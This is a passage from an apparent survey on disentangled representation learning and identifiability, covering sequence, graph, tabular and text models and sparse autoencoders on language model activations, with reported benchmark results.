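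With images, researchers can also check disentanglement by eye. They can change a latent slightly, decode the result and see whether, for example, only the colour has changed. *Disentangling by Factorising* (Kim and Mnih, 2018), which introduced FactorVAE, focused on images because the effects of factors are easy to see there. In a model of air-quality data, a small change to a latent alters several curves, and few people could tell from them whether one factor or several had changed.

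Image decoders also rely on the layout of pictures. A convolutional layer applies the same small filter everywhere, which works because neighbouring pixels are related and a shape looks much the same wherever it appears. The columns of a table have no such layout, since their order is arbitrary. Comparing sound signals point by point can mislead. Pure tones of 440 and 440.5 hertz sound almost identical, but if they start together, their waves are exactly opposite after one second, so the squared error between them becomes large. *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation* (2026) reports that current disentangled VAEs work on images but may be ineffective on tables.

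### Which guarantees carry over

Much of the theory doesn't depend on the type of data. *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (2025) defines disentanglement, up to the usual reordering and rescaling, for any observation made of $D$ numbers, such as an image's pixels, a second of sound or a row of a table. The impossibility theorem of Locatello and colleagues is just as general, and the guarantees for additive decoders and sparse actions are too, if the data meet their conditions.

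*End-to-End Identifiable Recurrent Switching Dynamical Systems* (2026) explains why the negative result also holds when the latents form clusters. A sufficiently flexible generator can split or merge clusters, so unlabelled data can't even determine how many there are. Any guarantee requires restricting either the generator or the distribution of the latents. In *Identifiability of deep generative models without auxiliary information*, Kivva and colleagues (2022) combine a mixture of Gaussian clusters with a restricted generator. If the generator is continuous, one-to-one and made of linear pieces, as many neural networks are, the data determine the latents up to a linear transformation and a shift. Under further conditions, the data also determine each latent separately and the discrete variables behind the clusters.

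Tables often violate these conditions. Suppose income is a continuous factor, but the table records only whether it lies between 20,000 and 30,000. Incomes of 21,000 and 29,000 then produce the same entry. Unless another column differs between them, the generator is not one-to-one and no encoder can tell them apart. The generator is also not smooth, because the entry jumps at the edges of the band. The proofs for additive decoders and interaction asymmetry compare derivatives, which are zero inside the band and don't exist at its edges.

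Discrete factors need different proofs and have their own identifiability problem. Suppose half of the patients smoke, half have diabetes, and the two are independent. A new factor, "smokes or has diabetes, but not both", is also true for half of the patients and independent of smoking, so a code that stores it instead of diabetes fits the data equally well.

Unequal frequencies can remove this ambiguity. If 30% of patients smoke and 40% have diabetes, and the two are independent, the four combinations have probabilities of 0.12, 0.18, 0.28 and 0.42. The original factors are then the only independent pair, except for versions that swap or relabel them. Synthetic image sets are usually ambiguous because they contain every combination equally often.

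*Learning Discrete Concepts in Latent Hierarchical Models* (2024) covers data with both discrete and continuous factors. Its conditions include that the generator is one-to-one and, when the discrete factors are fixed, continuous in the continuous ones. The first step recovers the combination of discrete values, up to relabelling. In the example, this sorts the patients into four groups but doesn't identify the two yes-or-no factors that define them. A second step separates those factors.

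Successive measurements in a sequence resemble each other, which violates the assumption of independent samples. SlowVAE and mechanism sparsity, described earlier, use this dependence. Graphs, which consist of nodes and links, don't fit a fixed list of $D$ numbers. A molecule with 50 atoms needs more entries than one with ten, and numbering the atoms differently gives a different list for the same molecule.

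### Static and dynamic codes

Models of sequences usually have one static code $s$ for the whole sequence and a dynamic code $d_t$ for each time step. In a video of a person smiling, $s$ should store the person's identity and $d_t$ the expression in frame $t$. A typical model assumes that the sequence arises as

$$p(s)\prod_{t=1}^{T} p(d_t|d_{<t})\,p(x_t|s,d_t),$$

where $d_{<t}$ stands for the earlier dynamic codes. To test the split, researchers exchange the static codes of two videos and check that the identities change places while the expressions stay.

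This test doesn't show whether the static code is disentangled. Identity includes age, sex and hair colour, and a static code that mixes all three can still pass because the test moves the whole code at once. The dynamic codes can also store static information by repeating it at every step.

Whether a factor is static or dynamic depends on the length of the recording. The season, for example, is static over a day but dynamic over a year. Static and dynamic factors can also interact, as when a change in lighting alters the apparent colour of someone's hair. Barami, Berman and colleagues (2025), in *Disentanglement Beyond Static vs. Dynamic*, suggest modelling several time scales instead, although their own benchmark keeps the static/dynamic split, with separate factors on each side.

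### A benchmark for several factors

The benchmark has four datasets of synthetic video, one of synthetic music and one of real air-quality measurements. The music set, dMelodies-WAV, contains two-bar melodies played by a simulated violin, trumpet, saxophone or flute. Five factors besides the instrument describe the key, scale, rhythm and chord patterns. The air-quality set contains 24-hour records of 13 measurements from 12 stations in Beijing, labelled with station, year, month, day and season.

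In the main test, Barami and colleagues keep the latents for one factor fixed and change the rest at random. A classifier should still recognise the fixed factor in the decoded sequence but do no better than chance at identifying the original values of the others. They apply this test to video and audio, but use only the three parts of DCI for air-quality data, because it is hard to say what a record should look like with its month swapped.

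Their own model, SSM-SKD, finds the static part of a sequence from how its code changes over time. The encoder turns each frame into a row of numbers $z_t$, and the model fits a matrix $A$ so that

$$z_{t+1} \approx z_t A.$$

Each eigenvalue of $A$ is the factor by which one component of the code grows or shrinks per step. A component with eigenvalue 1 stays the same, while one with eigenvalue 0.8 falls to about 11% of its size after ten steps. Describing complicated motion with a matrix in this way comes from Koopman operator theory. The earlier model SKD used several static components and fitted one matrix for a whole batch of sequences. SSM-SKD has a single static component and fits a separate matrix for each sequence, so that the component can store different static information for each one. The individual factors should then appear in the coordinates of this component.

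But the eigenvalues don't determine those coordinates. Rotating every code with a matrix $R$ changes $A$ to $R^{-1}AR$, which has the same eigenvalues. An encoder and decoder that adjust to the rotation will reconstruct and predict the sequences equally well. The rotation problem from the first section therefore remains within the static code, so any separation of the static factors has to come from the architecture or the training. Barami and colleagues acknowledge that methods in this area lack strong theoretical guarantees.

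Latents also have to be matched to factors, often by hand. Barami and colleagues automate this after training in two ways. The first method trains a classifier to predict each factor and checks which latents the classifier relies on. The second swaps groups of latents between sequences, decodes them and checks which factor changed. All reported results use the first method. With SKD on one video dataset, it raised the main test score from 0.69 to 0.70, and from 0.67 to 0.71 in a version of the test that samples new values for the changed latents.

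The table shows the results for SSM-SKD. The overall score averages all the tests that apply to a dataset, and the last column gives the highest DCI disentanglement score among five other methods.

| Dataset | Overall score | Disentanglement | Informativeness | Disentanglement, best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sprites (video) | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.57 |
| 3D Shapes (video) | 0.96 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
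| dSprites-Static (video) | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.95 | 0.23 |
| dSprites-Dynamic (video) | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| dMelodies-WAV (audio) | 0.55 | 0.13 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| Air quality (time series) | 0.42 | 0.12 | 0.43 | 0.16 |

SSM-SKD had the highest overall score on every dataset, although a plain VAE and a β-VAE tied with it on air quality. Overall scores are hard to compare across data types because they average ten tests for video, five for audio and three for air quality. The main test also gives fairly high scores to bad codes. On dSprites-Static, the plain VAE scored 0.60 on this test despite a DCI disentanglement score of 0.00, and on the music data four of the six methods scored exactly 0.63. Barami and colleagues note that the many terms for the changed factors dominate this score and push it upwards.

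The DCI columns are more comparable and show very little disentanglement outside video. The audio score may be low partly because five of the six music factors are dynamic, while SSM-SKD was designed to separate static ones. The air-quality labels are a poor substitute for generative factors. The month almost determines the season, so a latent for one also predicts the other, and the day of the month is unlikely to affect pollution.

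Barami and colleagues describe no deliberate shift between training and test data. Each synthetic dataset has as many sequences as there are possible combinations of factor values, which for the music is $4 \times 12 \times 3 \times 28 \times 2 \times 2 = 16{,}128$. If each combination occurs once, as these totals suggest, every test sequence is a new combination. But the training set contains about 70% of all combinations, so this resembles the easy condition of Montero and colleagues, in which a single combination is missing from training but many similar ones are present.

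They also used labels to choose each method's settings from about 100 candidates per dataset. The reported uncertainty comes from five evaluation runs, so it does not measure how much retraining the models with new random seeds would change the scores. Random seeds mattered a great deal in the experiments of Locatello and colleagues.

For videos without labels, the benchmark uses GPT-4o, a model that processes images and text, to list the factors that vary between pairs of videos and then label each video. On 100 clips from VoxCeleb, a collection of interview videos, its labels matched human ones for sex in every case, for hair colour in 84% and for shirt colour in 63%. On two synthetic datasets, the methods ranked in almost the same order with these labels as with the true ones, but their scores changed. SSM-SKD's disentanglement score on Sprites, for example, fell from 0.89 to 0.43. The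 labelling doesn't work for sound or air quality data. Better labels also wouldn't have fixed the models' failures on VoxCeleb. When Barami and colleagues used SSM-SKD to swap the sex of two speakers, the faces were blurry and the background remained entangled with the other factors.

Other research on time series does test distribution shifts, but often aims only to separate relevant features from irrelevant ones. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Time Series* (2025), a survey, describes methods that do this to cope with seasons, trends and unexpected events. The factors within each of the two groups can stay mixed.

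### Separate channels for the causes of a link

In a social network, a person may know some people from work and others from a climbing club. An ordinary graph network updates its description of the person by combining information from all these neighbours, which mixes the two reasons for a link. The survey *Graph Learning under Distribution Shifts* (2024) describes DisenGCN, which has a separate channel for each presumed reason and sends each neighbour's information mainly to the channel that best explains the link.

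To do this, the network describes every person once per channel. It compares the person with each neighbour in each channel and turns the similarities into shares that add up to 1. If a colleague has a similarity of 2 in the work channel and 0 in the climbing channel, the shares are

$$\frac{e^2}{e^2+e^0} \approx 0.88 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{e^0}{e^2+e^0} \approx 0.12.$$

The neural network updates each channel with the neighbours' information, weighted by these shares, and repeats the comparison. Colleagues who resemble each other gradually collect in the same channel. The channels are learned without labels, and data on real social networks rarely include why two people are linked, so it is hard to check whether a channel matches a real cause.

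Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangled Graph Self-supervised Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, apply channels to whole graphs, such as molecules. Their model, OOD-GCL, has two to five channels, each with its own small network that reads the entire graph. To make the channels store different factors, training repeats these steps:

1. Group the graphs by their codes in one channel. If that channel stores colour, each group should contain graphs of a similar colour.
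2. Within each group, train the other channels to match a graph with a slightly altered copy of itself and to distinguish it from other graphs.
3. Penalise differences between the groups in how well the other channels do this, which should discourage them from using colour.
4. Do the same for every other channel.

This training needs no labels. Li and colleagues then add a linear classifier and fine-tune the model on labelled graphs. They prove that the code is disentangled if the training loss reaches its minimum for every channel. In practice, disentanglement depends on the groups reflecting real factors, but the groups come from codes that the model is still learning.

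The test graphs differ from the training graphs. In Motif, the label depends only on a small pattern attached to a larger base graph, and either the type of base or the size of the graph changes. CMNIST consists of handwritten digits turned into graphs, with new colours at test time. In Molbbbp and Molhiv, the test molecules differ from the training molecules in size or in core structure, called the scaffold. The table gives accuracy in percent for Motif and CMNIST. For the molecules it gives the area under the ROC curve, where 50 is no better than guessing. Each value is averaged over ten runs.

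| Change at test time | Ordinary training | Best of 20 other methods | OOD-GCL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motif, base graph | 68.7 | 73.6 | 76.3 |
| Motif, size | 51.7 | 55.9 | 60.1 |
| CMNIST, colour | 28.6 | 36.4 | 41.9 |
| Molbbbp, scaffold | 68.1 | 70.8 | 72.9 |
| Molbbbp, size | 78.3 | 81.0 | 83.1 |
| Molhiv, scaffold | 69.6 | 71.2 | 74.1 |
| Molhiv, size | 59.9 | 61.6 | 63.4 |

OOD-GCL did best in all seven tests, though some of the gains are small compared with the variation between runs. On Molhiv with new sizes, it leads by 1.8 points, and its scores have a standard deviation of 2.6.

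Li and colleagues also tested the method with parts removed, which gives more direct evidence about disentanglement than comparing unrelated models. On CMNIST, accuracy was 41.9% for the full method, 35.0% without separate channels, and 35.2% with channels but no penalty on differences between groups. The results on Motif were similar, at 76.3%, 71.3% and 72.2% respectively. Separate channels therefore helped very little unless training also pushed them to store different information.

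None of these results shows that a channel recovered a true factor, because the tests only score the predicted labels. CMNIST would allow a direct check, since both the digit and the colour are known. One could train a probe for colour on each channel and see whether only one probe succeeds.

Newer work on graphs mostly has narrower aims. Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Size Generalization in Graph Neural Networks Through Disentangled Representation Learning*, separate out one known factor, graph size, and report gains of up to 6% over earlier models on real datasets. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Invariant Subgraph via Variance Contrastive Estimation under Distribution Shifts*, look for the part of a graph whose relation to the label stays the same when conditions change. *CGRL* (2026) reports consistent gains in classifying individual nodes under distribution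 shift. According to *Towards OOD Generalization in Dynamic Graphs via Causal Invariant Learning* (2026), the main methods for graphs under distribution shift do not account for how real graphs change over time.

### Factors that only some records have

A clinical record may contain a blood pressure, a diagnosis code and a yes-or-no answer about smoking. A VAE for such data needs a different reconstruction loss for each type of column, and the balance between these losses affects what the latent code stores. With squared error on unscaled columns, for example, recording height in centimetres instead of metres multiplies that column's loss by 10,000.

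Some factors also exist only for some patients. The course of one type of diabetes can vary in ways that are meaningless for a patient without the disease. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2021), in *Benchmarks, Algorithms, and Metrics for Hierarchical Disentanglement*, use this example to argue for tree-structured codes. Discrete variables, such as the type of disease, determine which branch applies to a patient, and only the latents on that branch are active.

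Such a tree can make the code much shorter. Suppose seven eighths of the records vary in one way, the rest vary in eight ways, and each latent takes 32 bits. A flat code needs eight latents for every record, or 256 bits. A tree needs one latent for most records and eight for the others, plus one bit to mark the kind of record. Its average is $28 + 32 + 1 = 61$ bits per record.

The method first finds the tree using an algorithm called MIMOSA, which compresses the data with an ordinary autoencoder and estimates the directions in which the codes vary around each point. MIMOSA then joins neighbouring points with similar directions into surfaces and builds the tree by checking which surfaces enclose others of lower dimension.

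A second algorithm, COFHAE, trains an autoencoder that follows this tree and switches off the latents that don't apply. It also penalises dependence between latents, as FactorVAE does, but only among records in which they are active. Without this restriction, the penalty would discourage the correct code, because two latents for the same disease are both switched off in every patient without it. This makes them strongly dependent over the whole dataset, even if they vary independently among patients who have the disease.

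Ross and Doshi-Velez tested the method on nine synthetic datasets, training each model five times. One dataset contains pictures of moons, stars and spaceships, in which only a spaceship can have a jet and only a jet has a length. The other eight contain time series of 64 steps, made of straight lines that may break into pieces with their own slopes or heights.

MIMOSA found the correct tree every time on eight of the nine datasets. On the ninth, the most complex time series, it missed two or three of the eight deepest groups and discarded about a quarter of the training points as outliers. The learned latents matched the true factors almost perfectly on six of the time series, and better than those of six flat methods on all nine datasets. In a separate test on one of the time series, a near-perfect match required the restricted penalty as well as the correct tree and group assignments.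 The ordinary FactorVAE penalty didn't seem to help.

The tree doesn't fully solve the identifiability problem, because several continuous latents in one group, such as the two coordinates of a spaceship, can still be mixed in ways that keep them independent. Ross and Doshi-Velez suggest this as one reason for the weaker results on the pictures. They leave better robustness to noise and tests on patient data to future work. Both matter for clinical records, where measurements are noisy and a rare subtype may have too few patients to form a clear surface.

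Some methods are now designed for tables, including *Structural Equation-VAE* (2025) and *A Systematic Framework for Tabular Data Disentanglement* (2026), but controlled tests with known factors and withheld combinations are lacking. *Enhancing Representation Learning on High-Dimensional, Small-Size Tabular Data* (2023) used real tables with many columns and few rows. In one comparison, a classifier trained on codes from an ensemble of VAEs beat the same kind of classifier trained on the raw data in seven of eight tasks, by up to 11%.

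That study measured disentanglement with total correlation, which is zero when the latents are independent. The rotated code in the first section has zero total correlation, even though each of its latents mixes two factors. The accuracy shows that the codes were useful for prediction, but neither measure shows that they separated the true factors.

### One standard for all data types

A convincing test would score the latents against known factors, include a deliberate shift between training and test data, and repeat training with different random seeds. The table shows which of these criteria each of the main studies meets.

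| Data | Study | Scored against known factors | Deliberate shift | Repeated runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic video and music | Barami and colleagues | Yes | None described | Five evaluation runs |
| Real air-quality records | Barami and colleagues | Only against date and station | None described | Five evaluation runs |
| Synthetic time series with a tree of factors | Ross and Doshi-Velez | Yes | None described | Five training runs |
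| Graphs | Li and colleagues (2024) | No, only label prediction | Yes | Ten runs |
| Real tables | *Enhancing Representation Learning on High-Dimensional, Small-Size Tabular Data* | No | None described | 25 runs |

No study in the table meets all three conditions. The music dataset would be an easy place to start, because its factors are known and it appears to contain every combination. Excluding all violin melodies in one key from training would remove only 336 of the 16,128 melodies and create the same kind of missing pair that the image models failed on.

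## Text and the activations of language models

Ordinary sentences, like most real data, aren't labelled with their underlying factors, and researchers don't agree on what those factors are. Zhang, Prokhorov and Shareghi (2021) note in *Unsupervised Representation Disentanglement of Text* that there is still debate about how meaning, grammar and word choice combine when people produce language.

A single word can also express several factors. In "she sang", the word "sang" expresses both the action and the past tense, and no part of it stands for the tense alone. "She" expresses person, number and gender together.

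Text is also discrete. Language models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and no token lies halfway between "cat" and "dog" the way a shape can lie halfway between left and right. As a latent changes gradually, the decoded sentence usually stays the same until a word suddenly changes. Theorems that rely on derivatives therefore don't apply directly, just as they don't for the income bands in a table.

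Most early work on text used labels to separate two broad blocks, such as style and content. Zhang and colleagues tested whether the unsupervised methods developed for images could separate individual factors of text.

### Autoencoders for sentences

They built two artificial datasets. Each sentence in the first, YNOC, gives a person's occupation and has four factors: year, name, occupation and city. Combining 10 years, 40 names, 20 occupations, 30 cities and three sentence templates gives 720,000 sentences. The second dataset, POS, has about 2.9 million sentences that follow simple grammatical patterns. Its factors are the parts of speech, with at most five words for each. POS is harder because a sentence may have two nouns or no adjective.

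Zhang and colleagues trained an ordinary autoencoder, a VAE, β-VAEs and two other VAE variants. All of them used recurrent networks, which process a sentence one word at a time. The models had four latents for YNOC and eight for POS, and each was trained five times.

The plain VAE hardly used its code, with an average of only 0.4 of the four latents active on YNOC. Its decoder predicts each word from the words before it, so it can produce plausible sentences without the code, and the KL term penalises any information the code carries. Zhang and colleagues therefore set β below 1, whereas work on images had raised it above 1. Even then, the β-VAEs used only about one latent on YNOC, too few to represent four factors separately. MAT-VAE, a variant that favours sparse codes, had 3.2 active latents and the lowest reconstruction error in its best setting.

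Zhang and colleagues scored the codes with six metrics developed for images. Three come from Higgins and colleagues, Kim and Mnih, and Eastwood and Williams, and the others from three 2018 papers by Chen and colleagues, Kumar and colleagues, and Ridgeway and Mozer. To compare the metrics, they constructed two perfectly disentangled codes for an artificial language with four factors. The best possible score is 100:

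| Metric | One latent per factor | Two latents per factor |
|---|---|---|
| Higgins and colleagues | 100 | 100 |
| Kim and Mnih | 100 | 100 |
| Ridgeway and Mozer | 100 | 100 |
| Chen and colleagues | 81.1 | 5.7 |
| Eastwood and Williams | 66.5 | 63.5 |
| Kumar and colleagues | 4.7 | 4.0 |

The metric of Chen and colleagues drops so sharply because it measures how much more information the best latent contains about a factor than the second best. If two latents encode the same factor, this difference is almost zero.

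The metrics also disagreed about the trained models, which differed little compared with the variation between runs. Zhang and colleagues counted how often each model placed in the top three on a metric, out of 18 such places per dataset. The best MAT-VAE took seven places on YNOC but only one on POS. The plain VAE took three on POS even though, on average, only 0.2 of its eight latents were active, so a high rank was weak evidence of disentanglement. The metric of Higgins and colleagues agreed best with the others overall, and Zhang and colleagues suggest trying it first for text.

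The better codes showed some sign of being useful. On two sets of real text, a classifier was most accurate with codes from MAT-VAE, though their sparsity may explain this. But Zhang and colleagues also took two high-scoring models for the artificial language and changed their latents one at a time. One model's output changed only in the first factor, and the other's only in the first two.

Much of the research has since moved from training small autoencoders on sentences to looking for factors inside large language models that already exist.

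### Sparse autoencoders

A language model computes a list of numbers, called an activation vector, for every token at each layer. According to the linear representation hypothesis, this vector is approximately a sum of directions, one for each concept present. The additive embeddings of vision models, described earlier, have the same form. A model may store more concepts than its vectors have dimensions, which researchers call superposition. The directions then can't all be perpendicular, so concepts interfere, but the interference can stay small if only a few concepts are present at a time.

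A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover these directions without labels. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) gives the usual equations. For an activation vector $h$, the encoder and decoder compute

$$a = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = \sum_f a_f d_f + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Each $d_f$ is a direction from a large learned dictionary, and $a_f \ge 0$ is how strongly it is active. Interpretability researchers call each of these directions a feature. The function $\sigma$ sets most of the values $a_f$ to zero, so that perhaps a hundred out of tens of thousands of features are active on a token. A common training objective is to minimise

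$$\|h - \hat h\|^2 + \lambda \sum_f a_f,$$

where the second term penalises activity. Other versions drop this term and keep only the $k$ largest values. After training, a person or another language model reads the texts that activate a feature most and writes a short description of it.

Suppose the activation vector has two numbers and the dictionary has three directions of length 1: $d_1 = (1, 0)$, $d_2 = (0, 1)$ and $d_3 = (0.6, 0.8)$. The vector $h = (3, 4)$ equals $3d_1 + 4d_2$, and the total activity is 7. It also equals $5d_3$, and the total activity is then 5. Both reconstructions are exact, so the penalty favours the second, which uses a single feature.

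The code with the lowest total activity isn't always the true one. Suppose the concepts behind $d_1$ and $d_2$ are both present with strength 2, which gives $h = (2, 2)$. The true code has a total activity of 4, but $0.5d_1 + 2.5d_3$ also equals $(2, 2)$ and has a total of only 3. The objective is therefore lower for a code that includes the absent concept behind $d_3$ and omits the present one behind $d_2$.

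The methods in earlier sections are designed to recover the factors that produced the data, while an SAE is trained to find a compact description of a model's activations. A generative factor such as the year in a YNOC sentence always has a value, but an SAE feature is inactive most of the time, so one factor may correspond to many features. The language model may also represent the year in a way that doesn't match the factor at all, and then even an SAE that described the activations perfectly would not recover the factor.

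### When sparsity determines the features

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) separates two questions about identifiability. The first is whether an activation vector determines its code when the dictionary is known. If two different codes with at most $k$ active features gave the same vector, their difference would give a combination of at most $2k$ directions that adds up to zero. The code is therefore unique if no such combination exists. The example above fails this test because any three directions in a plane can be combined to give zero.

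Large random dictionaries usually pass the test if the vectors have on the order of $k\log(n/k)$ dimensions, where $n$ is the number of concepts. For a million concepts with 100 active at once, Barin-Pacela and colleagues calculate that about 920 dimensions are enough for a nonlinear method, while a linear readout needs about 20,000. Both figures leave out unknown constant factors. The activations of a typical language model have about 4,000 dimensions, so they might determine concepts that linear probes can't recover accurately.

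The second question is whether the activations determine the dictionary. Classical results on sparse coding show that they do if the codes are sparse enough and the data contain enough different combinations of features. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves a version of this result that allows more features than dimensions and doesn't require knowing the number of features.

These results don't guarantee that an SAE will find the right dictionary. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) derives an optimal solution for a simplified SAE and shows that it often gets the features wrong. In one example, three features have true strengths of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, but the last two point in opposite directions and partly cancel. The SAE recovers 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so the second feature, which is actually the strongest, looks weaker than the first, and the third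 disappears. Recovery is guaranteed only in the limit where features are so rare that two almost never occur together, whereas a sentence in ordinary language probably contains many concepts at once.

*I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) derives concept directions without SAEs, from an identifiability theorem for models trained to predict the next token. The difference between the representations of "man" and "woman" should be close to the difference between those of "king" and "queen", because both pairs differ mainly in gender. The theory also implies that a linear classifier can detect such a concept. But it describes the language model's own representations, so it doesn't show that an SAE's dictionary will contain a direction for gender.

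### Probes on shifted text

If SAE features matched real concepts, a classifier that used only a few of them should have less opportunity to rely on accidental patterns in its training data. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page. They trained two kinds of probe using activations from layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, an open language model. One used a small set of SAE features, chosen because their average activity differed most between the two classes. The other was an ordinary linear probe that used the activations directly. They scored both by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

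With plenty of balanced training data, the SAE probe beat the baseline on only 2.2% of the datasets. It also had no overall advantage when training examples were few, one class was rare or some labels were wrong.

For eight tasks, Kantamneni and colleagues also used test sets that differed from the training data, with 300 examples each. Three were in another language, three changed the names of historical figures or replaced them with cartoon characters, and two were harder versions of tests of grammar and logical entailment. The ordinary probe usually generalised better on these test sets too.

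One task was to detect the phrase "living room". A single feature, described as responding to mentions of living rooms, had an AUC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 after translation into French. It didn't respond to the French phrase at all, and in a test comparing English with 15 other languages, it was always most active on the English version. Its description was accurate for English text but too broad overall.

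To test whether irrelevant features caused the losses on shifted data, the researchers had a language model rank eight features by their descriptions, then removed the lowest-ranked ones. This raised the AUC on shifted data by 0.024 for "living room" and by 0.052 for a second task, but didn't help on a third. The gains were much smaller than the losses from the shift. The descriptions also didn't reliably predict which features would perform well. Of the eight "living room" features, the one that performed best on French text was described as responding to objects and materials in scientific experiments.

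*Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) proves that a classifier that uses few features transfers to new data, as originally hoped, if the features that it and the true rule depend on have the same distribution as in training. The distribution of the other features can change. The "living room" feature violates this condition because its activity changes with the language.

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a more detailed test on a single task, detecting whether a user's request is harmful. They used 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples and 3,850 shifted test examples. The shifted examples came from different sources and included harmless requests that look harmful, as well as new kinds of jailbreak (wording meant to get a model to comply with a harmful request).

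A linear probe on the activations had an AUC of 1.0 on training and validation data and about 0.999 on the shifted set. Single SAE features did much worse. Probes with about 20 features fitted the training data and did well on familiar test data but distinctly worse on the shifted set. Training the SAE further on conversations closed only about half the gap to the linear probe.

Part of the problem was information missing from the SAE's reconstruction. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the reconstructed activations instead of the originals, its score fell by 0.0018 on familiar test data but by 0.048 on shifted data, about 27 times as much. Testing only on familiar data can therefore make an SAE appear to preserve a concept almost perfectly. After the SAE was trained further on conversations, the drops were 0.0024 and 0.039.

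The two studies are not fully independent, because both used versions of the same language model and SAEs from the same collection, Gemma Scope. Kantamneni and colleagues repeated their main comparisons on Llama-3.1-8B and got similar results, but did not repeat their tests on shifted data.

### The encoder or the dictionary

Barin-Pacela and colleagues argue that sparse codes are still worth pursuing despite these failures. They generated artificial activations from known concepts and left out certain combinations during training. For example, concept 1 might appear with concept 2, and concept 2 with concept 3, but never 1 with 3. A classifier can then partly rely on concept 2 to detect concept 1, which fails when 1 and 3 appear together. Image models failed on the same kind of missing pair.

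They replace the SAE's encoder with a separate search for each activation vector. The search starts with every feature at zero, repeatedly adjusts the code to reduce the reconstruction error, and sets small values to zero. With the true dictionary, it led to about 97% accuracy on the missing combinations, even with 10,000 concepts, so the activations contained the necessary information.

Using the same search with the SAE's dictionary hardly helped, because many of its directions were wrong. Brady and colleagues had improved image recognition by searching through a decoder, but this works only if the decoder is good enough. Barin-Pacela and colleagues also learned a dictionary with a classical method that alternates between searching for codes and updating the directions. With up to 500 concepts, this method reached 92% accuracy on missing combinations, compared with 83% for a linear probe.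 With 10,000 concepts, it no longer recovered the true concepts well and did worse than the linear probe. In a smaller test with 100 concepts, more training data helped the classical method but not the SAEs.

On real activations from the language model Gemma-2-2B, the classical method averaged 95.8% over eight text classification tasks, compared with 95.6% for a linear probe and 94.6% for an SAE. These tests used only familiar data. Barin-Pacela and colleagues note that no public benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts in natural text, so the advantage on missing combinations has not been confirmed outside artificial data.

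### Different random seeds

If an SAE recovers real structure, training it again from a different random start should produce much the same dictionary. Researchers compare two dictionaries by matching each direction in one with a similar direction in the other. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) counts a feature as paired if its cosine similarity with its match is above 0.7, where 1 means the directions are identical.

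How many features reappear depends strongly on the settings. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that after training on a billion tokens, about 64% of features were stable when the SAE kept 64 active features per token. This fell to 56% with 128 active features and to almost zero with 256. Six statistics from a single training run predicted feature stability with an AUC of 0.87, compared with 0.61 for activation frequency. Users could therefore filter out many unstable features without training a second SAE.

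The unstable features may matter less than you would expect from their number. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that stable features carry most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and predict text. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text.

Gerasimov and colleagues also found that groups of unstable features can reflect a stable structure. Two SAEs may find the same plane in activation space but describe it with different pairs of directions. This resembles the rotation problem from the first section. The data determine the plane but not the individual directions within it, just as they determine only a block of factors in some of the theorems on sparse actions.

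A feature that SAEs learn with every random seed can still fail on new data. For example, if the training data is mostly English, every SAE might learn the same English-only feature for living rooms.

### New languages, contexts and models

*Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) argues that SAEs trained only on English poorly represent patterns shared between languages, and recommends training on several languages. This might help with failures like the one on French text, but shared features need not represent shared meanings. *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) looked for features that were active in at least four of six languages just before a model answered a problem. The most consistent ones responded to punctuation, words that introduce an answer (such as "is") and the start of a reasoning step. *Multilingual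 Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) cites more favourable evidence that SAE features can match the same concept across languages, although its title emphasises the writing system.

Features can also change when the language stays the same. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared six ways of changing a prompt across 27 existing SAEs. For all 1,000 prompts, adding context or a wrapper around the prompt changed the selected features more, on average, than small edits within it. The changes followed a consistent pattern that also appeared in new variants of the prompts, so they were not just noise. A rule based on a feature's activity in short prompts may need adjusting for longer ones.

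According to Barin-Pacela and colleagues, the evidence on how well SAEs handle changes of subject matter is mixed. In earlier studies, SAEs trained on general text often failed to find concepts that worked across domains, while SAEs for specialised fields such as medicine and pathology transferred more reliably. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026), which tested SAEs on images, points out that training for reconstruction doesn't guarantee how features will behave outside the training data.

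Applying an SAE to a fine-tuned version of its language model is another kind of shift. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a Qwen model on mathematical reasoning mainly changed a small subset of features. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) uses an SAE from the original model to track such changes, on the grounds that the SAE stays fixed. Any change in the SAE's output must then come from the language model, but a feature may no longer mean the same thing, because fine-tuning could give an old direction a new purpose.

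Reconstruction error can't settle this question either. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) applied existing SAEs to models with half their weights removed. With one removal method, the share of variance the SAE left unexplained rose from 1.1% to 2.4% on a Gemma 3 model. With a cruder method, it rose to 7.7%, and the average number of active features fell from 11.4 to 4.5. The low error in the first case shows that the old directions still describe the activations well, but each direction may respond to different texts than before.

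### Features for discovery

A linear probe needs labels for a concept someone has already chosen, whereas an SAE can also find concepts nobody thought to look for. Defenders of SAEs consider this their main use.

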